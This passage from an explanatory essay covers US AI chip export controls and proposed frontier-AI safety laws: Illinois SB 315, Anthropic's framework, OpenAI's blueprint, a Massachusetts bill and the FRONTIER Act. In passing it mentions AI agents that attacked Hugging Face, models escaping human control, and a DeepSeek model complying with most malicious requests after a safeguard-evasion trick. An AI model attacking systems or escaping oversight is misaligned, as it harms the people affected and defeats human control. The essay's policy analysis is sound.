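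Enforcement is weaker than the written rules. An exporter is generally liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, where its products would end up, and BIS has had trouble inspecting customers in China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites prosecutors' charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This can be legal because the law covers chip sales but not remote access to the chips.

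### What Anthropic has asked for

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 persuaded many people that the controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in an essay that the forum LessWrong reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that cheaper training doesn't make chips less important, because companies spend the savings on training better models.

That month the outgoing Biden administration had issued the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system. Close allies could buy chips freely, China and Russia could buy almost none, and most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import. The rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29, urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic wanted a lower limit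 on what the middle group of countries could buy without review, and more money for enforcement. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the next day, described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters.

The administration rescinded the rule in May. That summer it allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China in return for 15% of the proceeds. Anthropic objected to this in its response to the White House's AI plan. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told senators that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had admitted to a shortage of "key core technologies". Chhabra (2025) thought this weakness should sharpen America's focus. The same month President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority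 for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In an interview at Davos in January, Amodei called such sales crazy and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

By May 2026 Anthropic had expanded its proposals, asking Congress and the administration to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres and tighten the controls on chipmaking machines. It also wanted a law making clear that it is illegal to carry out "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on outputs harvested from a competitor's. In June Amodei called two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step". He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

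### American policy in December 2026

Congress is close to giving Anthropic most of what it wants on chip exports. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act entered the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July. The push became urgent in November because of a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down briefly after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips (Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)).

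On December 3 the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach three measures to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described their main provisions:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
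- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules. In a late compromise, companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they had not done so by December 4. Until they do, the January rule allows licensed H200 sales, though Nvidia has stopped making them.

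### The argument from a lead

Anthropic argues that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, and that chips are the one essential ingredient it lacks. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its export controls. In the past, authoritarian governments needed many people to watch and coerce everyone else. Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove that limit, and that whichever country has it first will gain a large military advantage.

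Anthropic also argues that a long American lead would make AI safer. If Chinese laboratories were close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. A long lead could give both time to be careful and let the United States negotiate with China from a stronger position. Anthropic has some evidence that it matters which country leads. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The Commerce Department's CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

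In July 2025 Anthropic named strict export controls and transparency standards together as the next steps for securing American leadership. Export controls slow foreign competitors, while light rules such as transparency standards avoid slowing American developers. But a lead is a better argument for strict domestic rules than for light ones, because the more the controls extend it, the weaker the competitive objection to licensing or approval before release becomes. Amodei's proposed waiting period of up to 90 days would use up at most a quarter of a 12-month lead, though it could use up all of a three-month lead.

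### Whether companies would spend a lead on caution

One well-documented use of a lead in AI is to fix security flaws before competitors have models that can exploit them. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, before any comparable model was generally available. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. This lead is valuable even if competitors catch up later, which matters because Chinese companies often publish their models' weights.

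It is less clear that a lead makes the companies themselves more careful. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts it in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He cites Stuart Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of an AI race, in which each team decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. When teams know only their own abilities, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous if ability counts for little, but safer if it counts for a lot. This result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's margin, so it doesn't refute Anthropic, but it does show that the link between competition and danger is less simple than Anthropic's paper suggests.

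A bigger problem, judging from experience, is that Anthropic's closest competitors are American. When Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, and when it chose to wait 14 days instead of 60 to 90, the companies it most needed to keep up with were OpenAI and Google. Export controls don't restrain that competition, and may even intensify it by leaving more chips for American laboratories to buy. A lead over China gives American companies time to work on safety, but probably only a law that binds all of them would make them use it that way.

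### Whether the controls slow China

In May Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months". The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best Chinese model with published weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October Epoch AI estimated that models with published weights were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. After four years of controls, the lead is far short of 12 to 24 months.

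A rough calculation suggests that America's lead ought to be longer. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a developer with one-eleventh of the leader's computing power would need about 28 months to match the leader's current model. A three-month gap would mean that the leader had only about 30% more computing power. Total national computing power is not the same as the computing power behind one model, but the difference between 28 months and three is so large that something else must be helping the Chinese laboratories.

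Anthropic attributes the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls alone won't produce the lead Anthropic wants, because Chinese companies can keep copying the models American companies sell to the public. Anthropic replies that distillation also takes a lot of computing power, so fewer chips would make it harder.

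Other analysts think the controls are making Chinese companies less dependent on American chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic companies would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and reports that Beijing encourages companies to avoid American chips.

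Anthropic answers that China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls, and that the results are poor. It cites an analysis predicting that Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The forecast of a half share is consistent with this, because blocking imports raises the domestic share of a market even if domestic production hardly grows. On efficiency, Anthropic replies, as supporters of compute caps do, that finding better algorithms also takes chips.

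The evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the next few years, but there is little evidence about the longer run. Ding considers the timescale the central question. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, as electricity and other general technologies did, a temporary lead is worth less and an independent Chinese chip industry is a more serious drawback of pursuing it. He mocks transformative AI as "always two years away from being two years away". His historical argument is persuasive for armies and factories, which take years to reorganise around a new tool, but less so for hacking, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no such reorganisation.

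If Congress passes the three bills and closes the loopholes, and Chinese models are still only three months behind in 2028, then Anthropic was wrong that a lack of chips was holding them back.

### Self-interest and consistency

Nvidia reacted angrily to Anthropic's 2025 submission. "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI," its spokesperson said, according to the blog Times of Ahmedabad (2025). Nvidia also dismissed the stories of chips smuggled with lobsters and in fake pregnancy bumps as tall tales. The company had a point about motives, because Anthropic benefits when Chinese competitors can't get chips and when it doesn't have to bid against them. BIS evidently took the competition for chips seriously, since it required exporters to serve American customers first.

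But Nvidia had at least as much money at stake as Anthropic, and Nvidia was wrong to scoff at claims of smuggling. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to the companies responsible, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Amodei also made his sharpest attack on chip sales two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

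Many safety advocates also want chip controls, but not to win a race. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict chips everywhere, including in the United States, and the location tracking in the Chip Security Act would help inspectors verify compliance. These advocates reject the idea that America should use the time gained to build superintelligence first. They can also point out that the race argument is easy to use against safety rules, and that Altman and Trump have both used it that way.

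Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that these talks will go best if America is well ahead. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, including any future agreement that relies on monitoring devices built into the chips. Both could be right, because a government that is behind has more reason to want a deal but less reason to trust the country that held it back. Anthropic does not consider this possible loss of trust in its paper.

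Anthropic's support for export controls is also in tension with its position on domestic regulation. In 2024 it opposed letting California enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, because it doubted that officials knew enough to set them. Export controls are a full licensing system with fixed numerical thresholds, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to avoid those thresholds. Yet Anthropic responded to these failures by calling for stricter controls and a bigger enforcement budget.

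Anthropic was partly justified in trusting the US government with Nvidia's exports sooner than with its own models. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, but in 2024 they had no comparable measure of a model's safety. If officials wrongly block an export, Nvidia loses a sale, whereas a badly designed safety standard could misdirect every laboratory's work. Anthropic's *Policy* page adds that democratic governments answer to their people and authoritarian ones do not. That explains why Anthropic would trust the US government over China's, but not why it trusted US officials to control chip exports before it trusted them to regulate models.

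The complaint was strongest in 2025, when Anthropic wanted licences for chip exports but only disclosure requirements for itself. It has been weaker since June 2026, when Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block Anthropic's releases and, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes, the administration restricted foreign access to the company's most advanced models.

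## Outside audits and Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Shortly before it asked for that blocking power, Anthropic backed an Illinois bill that requires audits as well as disclosure. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, copies most of California's SB 53 and adds a yearly audit by an outside body, which neither California nor New York requires. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May. Bill Cunningham, who had introduced the separate Illinois bill to shield developers from lawsuits, became a co-sponsor, although SB 315 contains no such shield. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

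### What the Illinois auditors will check

The audits start on January 1, 2028, and apply to the same large developers as SB 53. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with its duties to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models and avoid misleading statements. If the company has departed from these duties in any important way, the auditor explains how and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority to do the job.

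Auditors may read the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes, but the company can require them to read on its premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials have a right only to the redacted copy, so they can't easily tell whether the company has removed something embarrassing and called it a trade secret. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

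California has no such check, so when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, nobody with access to the company's records had to give a second opinion. An Illinois auditor would have to give one. But the audit covers compliance, not how dangerous the company's models are. The auditor doesn't have to test any models, and a company can pass by following a framework that promises very little.

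From 2027, large developers will also have to register with Illinois to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. To register, they must file a statement of their ownership and contacts and pay a share of the law's running costs. Registration resembles a licence, except that the state cannot refuse it on safety grounds and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Amodei counts SB 315 among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. But Anthropic's support for the bill was a change from the previous year, when the company did not ask California to restore the outside evaluator to SB 53.

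### Why Anthropic asked for more

On June 10, twelve days after the Illinois legislature finished work on SB 315, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework together with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei argued that disclosure had been appropriate when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that this period was over. He wanted governments to regulate frontier models like aircraft, requiring developers to put them through technical tests and blocking or reversing the release of any model that was not safe enough.

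Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Firefox's developers had used to fix security bugs. Attackers can also use such a model to find flaws, and Amodei thought that models of this class could disrupt the financial system, vital infrastructure and national security. He expected that biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from models acting on their own shortly after.

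This is good evidence about hacking but much weaker evidence about biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, which the framework also covers. According to Amodei himself, only the cyber risks had clearly arrived by June. If legislators should wait until it is clear what form a danger will take, as he had argued about 2023 and 2024, most of the framework came too early. The attack on Hugging Face a month later made loss of control look much less speculative, but he could not have known about that in June.

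The framework relies on evaluators, so legislators need not understand every danger in advance. This is a better defence of the new position, but Anthropic could have proposed evaluators in July 2025 too. The main change by June 2026 was that being wrong had become more dangerous, because models could now do serious damage.

Amodei had also expected transparency to supply the evidence for later laws. The discovery he relied on came from Anthropic's work on its own model rather than from a report that a state had required a company to publish. This suggests that Anthropic's voluntary disclosure did more to change its policy than SB 53 did. It doesn't prove that the plan failed, because the law had been in force for only five months.

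Amodei acknowledged that governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. He chose not to propose them yet, for the same reason he had not proposed compulsory testing in 2024.

### What the framework would require

Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for Congress. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's SB 53 sets a computing threshold ten times as high and has no spending test. An agency would review the framework's criteria every year. Anthropic suggested that the agency might eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, since the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

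Developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Compared with the 2025 outline, this list adds hacking by a model's users and drops chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The most important new document is a risk report, which a company would publish at least every six months. It would cover every model the company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. For each of the four risks, the company would describe what its models can do, how somebody might cause a catastrophe with them, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The public version should let a reader reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as somebody who had seen all the company's information. This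 is a demanding standard, because the facts that matter most may be too dangerous to publish.

Companies would have 15 days to report safety incidents to the agency. Anthropic's definition of an incident improves on SB 53's by counting the theft of a model's weights even if nobody got hurt. The other categories match SB 53's, so it would be equally unclear under either whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack.

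Each company would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports, access to the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish a review of the latest risk report, stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the company's assessment of any of the four risks. The company could forbid it to reveal technical secrets but generally could not stop it from publishing criticism. Unlike an Illinois auditor, which could pass a company that honestly followed a poor framework, this evaluator would have to judge how dangerous the models were.

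The framework also addresses the theft of models, a gap in what Anthropic proposed in 2025. Companies would have to protect their models against outsiders and their own employees, and pay experts to try to break in. They would tell the agency what kinds of weakness the experts found and whether the companies had fixed them. Evaluators with access to models without the usual safeguards would need strong security too, since otherwise a thief could steal the models from them.

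Fines would increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic did not suggest a rate, but at 1%, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $500 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to exclude. Compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits.

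Anthropic also became more demanding about federal preemption. In 2025, Amodei was willing to let a national transparency standard replace state transparency laws. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous federal one. Under the framework, a rigorous law is one at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes for catastrophic risks. Anthropic proposes that even then Congress should override state law only on the specific subjects it has chosen to regulate.

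The second half of the framework is about surviving an attack. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They would also stockpile respirators for essential workers and prepare to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws. These measures matter because rules for American developers do little about models published by others, and protections such as respirators work regardless of where a pathogen came from.

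### When the government could step in

Anthropic did not settle on one way to stop a dangerous model. It offered a range of options and said that legislators could begin with a light version. In one approach, an agency would read the reports and reviews and look for any of four violations:

1. The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
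3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job well.
4. The company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

If the agency found a violation, it could seek a fine or bar the company from releasing more models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to a model already in use. A legislature could adopt only the fines, which would let the government deter dangerous releases but not block them. The framework therefore allows for a much weaker law than Amodei's essay proposes.

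Congress could also combine the proposed safeguards against abuse in different ways. It could require the agency to sue for every remedy, with temporary orders or a fast-track case if a catastrophe seemed imminent. It could also allow officials to intervene only after finding one of the listed violations, and not based on their own view of a model's danger. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and companies could appeal to a court quickly.

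Anthropic had a recent reason to want such limits. Rozen writes that the government had blacklisted the company on national security grounds that year for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The drawback of the limits is that they leave the decision about danger largely to the evaluator. For example, government scientists might learn from secret intelligence that terrorists are using a model to design a pathogen, even though the evaluator has concluded that the model is safe. If Congress had adopted the strictest safeguard, the agency could not act on what its scientists knew unless it showed that the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time, which might not be true.

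The comparison with aircraft also makes the framework sound stricter than it is. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before its design can carry passengers, but the framework doesn't require approval before a model is deployed. It requires a system card when a company releases a much more capable model, but the evaluator doesn't have to finish its review first. A company could publish its risk report in January, release a new model in February and have no outside review of that model until the summer. If the review was alarming, the agency could use its blocking power by asking a court to restrict the model, but millions of people might have used it by then.

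Even so, the framework is a large departure from Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which the company opposed letting a state act on the quality of a safety plan before a disaster was imminent. Under the framework, an evaluator's finding of significant risk would be enough to justify a ban on further releases, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Because so much depends on the evaluator, a company has a strong reason to look for a lenient one. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) described growing support for independent assessment. But a month later CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) noted that lawmakers were still learning about its pitfalls.

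In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules stop a company from buying a favourable report directly, but an auditor could still worry about next year's contract, which may be a large part of its income if there are only a few possible clients.

Anthropic calls the resulting danger "evaluator shopping". Suppose five evaluators examine a model with a serious hidden danger, and each has an independent 30% chance of missing it. If the law assigns one of them at random, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can pick whichever of the five would pass it, the chance rises to 83%, the probability that at least one of them misses the danger. The company can do this without paying for five evaluations, by reading the evaluators' earlier reviews and talking to them before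 signing a contract. Over time the stricter evaluators would lose business, and the rest would learn to be less strict.

Anthropic suggested that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high. This would remove the reward for leniency, since a harsh review would not affect which company an evaluator got next. Assigning two evaluators instead of one would reduce the chance of missing the danger to 9% in the example, but only if they didn't share blind spots.

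Under pooled funding, developers or the government would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so an evaluator could criticise a company without losing that company's money. But a company that could still choose its evaluator would choose a lenient one, so pooled funding needs random assignment to work well. The industry as a whole might also press for a small fund and quick evaluations. The framework presents pooled funding and random assignment only as possibilities for governments to consider.

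There is some evidence that the combination works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for pollution auditors to be assigned to factories at random and paid from a central pool, and for inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. However, the inspectors could check those audits by measuring the same chimney again, whereas a second AI evaluator who disagrees with the first may only be offering another opinion.

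Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticises Illinois for having no licence, certification or registry for its auditors, and no board to discipline them. Accounting firms know how to check a company's controls but may know little about frontier models, and the researchers who can test those models may never have done an audit. Anthropic wants governments to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help new organisations get started.

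The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private evaluators are necessary. They are useful when the government has too much work to do itself, as with the many cloud computing services that sell to federal agencies. But there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could examine them directly. Government staff would not depend on the developers for fees, and they could use classified information about weapons. The institute concedes that the government would have to recruit from the laboratories it examined, which would create other conflicts of interest unless it had rules on recusal and waiting periods between jobs.

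Anthropic partly agrees. It would ideally like a government agency that could do everything an independent evaluator does, and thinks such an agency might eventually replace private evaluators. Because there are so few developers to examine, Congress has a good case for starting with the agency. The main argument for private evaluators is that a government can lose interest or become hostile, and then it helps if someone else is allowed to examine the developers.

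### The executive order and OpenAI's blueprint

The Trump administration had taken a smaller step at the start of June with its executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The order set up what the Institute for Security and Technology calls voluntary preclearance, in which developers may choose to let the government examine a model before release. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental move and said that Anthropic's proposal went further. However, developers may find a voluntary scheme hard to refuse when the government is also a customer and controls exports.

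On June 2, eight days before Anthropic released its framework, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. The law would require the most capable models to undergo testing before release by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide whether to release the model. The law would also require a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois, and periodic assessments by organisations that CAISI had certified.

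| | Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | A private auditor | CAISI, plus private auditors and assessors | A private evaluator, perhaps later a government agency |
| Does anyone have to assess the model's danger? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must this happen before release? | No | Yes, unless CAISI misses its deadline | No |
| Can the government block a model? | No | No | Yes, if the legislature chooses that option |
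| State laws on the same risks | Not applicable | Congress would override them | Congress would leave them unless its own law was at least as strong |

OpenAI's proposal would have a model tested in time to prevent a mistake, but the government could not act on the result. Anthropic's would let the government act, though possibly after the damage had been done. A law combining OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's remedies would be close to the pre-deployment approval that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023.

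The institute's sharpest criticism of OpenAI concerns the deadline. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release its model without penalty, so a heavy workload at the agency would weaken the rule. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, which would have to pay for experts who could earn far more in the industry. The institute suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. It also warns that Congress could override the state laws at once, while the federal tests and auditors meant to replace them could take years to arrive.

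### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts could bring part of Anthropic's framework into law before Congress acts. In July its Senate added rules for frontier developers to a 337-page economic development bill, *Senate No. 3228* (2026). An amendment from Senator Rush, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois and a separate independent evaluation of the models at least every 120 days. Both duties would begin in January 2027, a year before the Illinois audits.

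The amendment is evidently based on Anthropic's framework, which it resembles closely and sometimes phrase for phrase. Developers would publish a risk report every 180 days, and the evaluator would review the report's rigour, redactions and conclusions. The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provided the money. Until then, the developer could pay the evaluator. The amendment is stricter than Illinois about independence, because it rules out any financial dependence on the developer and makes evaluators disclose their other recent work for that developer. But it gives nobody the power to block a model, and it doesn't assign evaluators at random.

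An evaluation every 120 days would be frequent. The amendment also requires the developer to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report, so a company that published reports every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year. That is a lot of work for a profession that barely exists, but a yearly evaluation could miss several generations of models.

On September 3, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported the disagreement between the companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that safety groups sided with Anthropic. OpenAI had written to the legislators in August asking them to copy Illinois instead, and later said that independent assessment should be a federal matter. Google objected that no testing standards existed yet, so neither the results nor compliance would be certain.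 Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) summarises both companies' positions.

Google's objection is close to the one Anthropic made against SB 1047, and it has some merit. The attorney general would have up to a year after the act took effect to produce the plan for evaluators, and the first evaluations could be due before then. But a company would only have to hire a competent evaluator, provide access and accept publication of the results, not pass the evaluation, and it could do all of that without an agreed test. The lack of standards would matter much more if a bad result could keep a model off the market.

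OpenAI's preference for a federal rule is consistent with its blueprint, which also called for independent assessments. However, Congress had not passed one, and a state that waited for it might wait years. If Massachusetts copied Illinois, auditors would check whether companies keep their promises, but no outsider would judge whether their models are safe.

The bill's fate had not been decided by early December. The House had passed its own version by 148 to 2 without any rules for frontier AI. Since July 30, six legislators from the two chambers, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, had been trying to agree on a common text. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the chairman of the House budget committee doubted whether legislators would finish all 12 bills then under negotiation,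 while the Senate's budget chairman was optimistic. If the chambers do not agree by January 5, the bill dies and its supporters will have to start again in the next session.

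## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Even if Massachusetts enacts its evaluation rules, Congress could override them. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would have overridden such rules. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce shut down a dangerous model. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would have overridden much the same state laws, but would have required the government to get a court's permission to stop a model.

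### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill began as a discussion draft in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), preempts state law only on particular subjects, but without the three-year limit. It sorts developers into three tiers, based on computing power and on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

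| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

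A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds in the table but not lower them. If better algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP, only Congress could bring that developer under the act.

The act defines a safety incident more broadly than California's SB 53. Losing control of a model counts even if nobody gets hurt, and so does any unauthorised access to its weights. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Breaking the disclosure rules could cost a company $1 million per day of violation.

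### Licensed evaluators

To get a licence, an evaluator would submit a plan describing the tests it will use, how it will check that a company has fixed its problems, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete. An evaluator would also lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had found the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

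That gives a lenient evaluator something to lose, although the developer still chooses which licensed evaluator to hire. The act also makes evaluators immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Immunity may attract firms that would otherwise fear being ruined by lawsuits, but it leaves loss of the licence as almost the only penalty for careless work.

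The evaluator would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the evaluator would then have a week to judge whether that is enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator would have a week to report it. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. These rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

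The evaluator must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Regulators in other industries would not accept anything like a 1% chance of so large a disaster. An evaluator who is optimistic about AI's benefits could approve almost any model.

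An unfavourable assessment also has limited consequences. The act penalises a company that refuses access or hides a report, but it does not expressly penalise one that fails to make a recommended correction. The Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise, the government's main recourse against a company with inadequate safeguards is the emergency power, which it can use only when a risk is imminent.

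### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

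The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A material risk that exists today therefore arguably qualifies, even if the disaster itself could be months away.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would take effect when the company received it. Normally the company would get notice and a chance to correct the problem before the order was issued, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. The orders would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not release the same system under another name.

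Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. A company could sue to stop any official who tried to do so another way.

### State law and Trahan's revision

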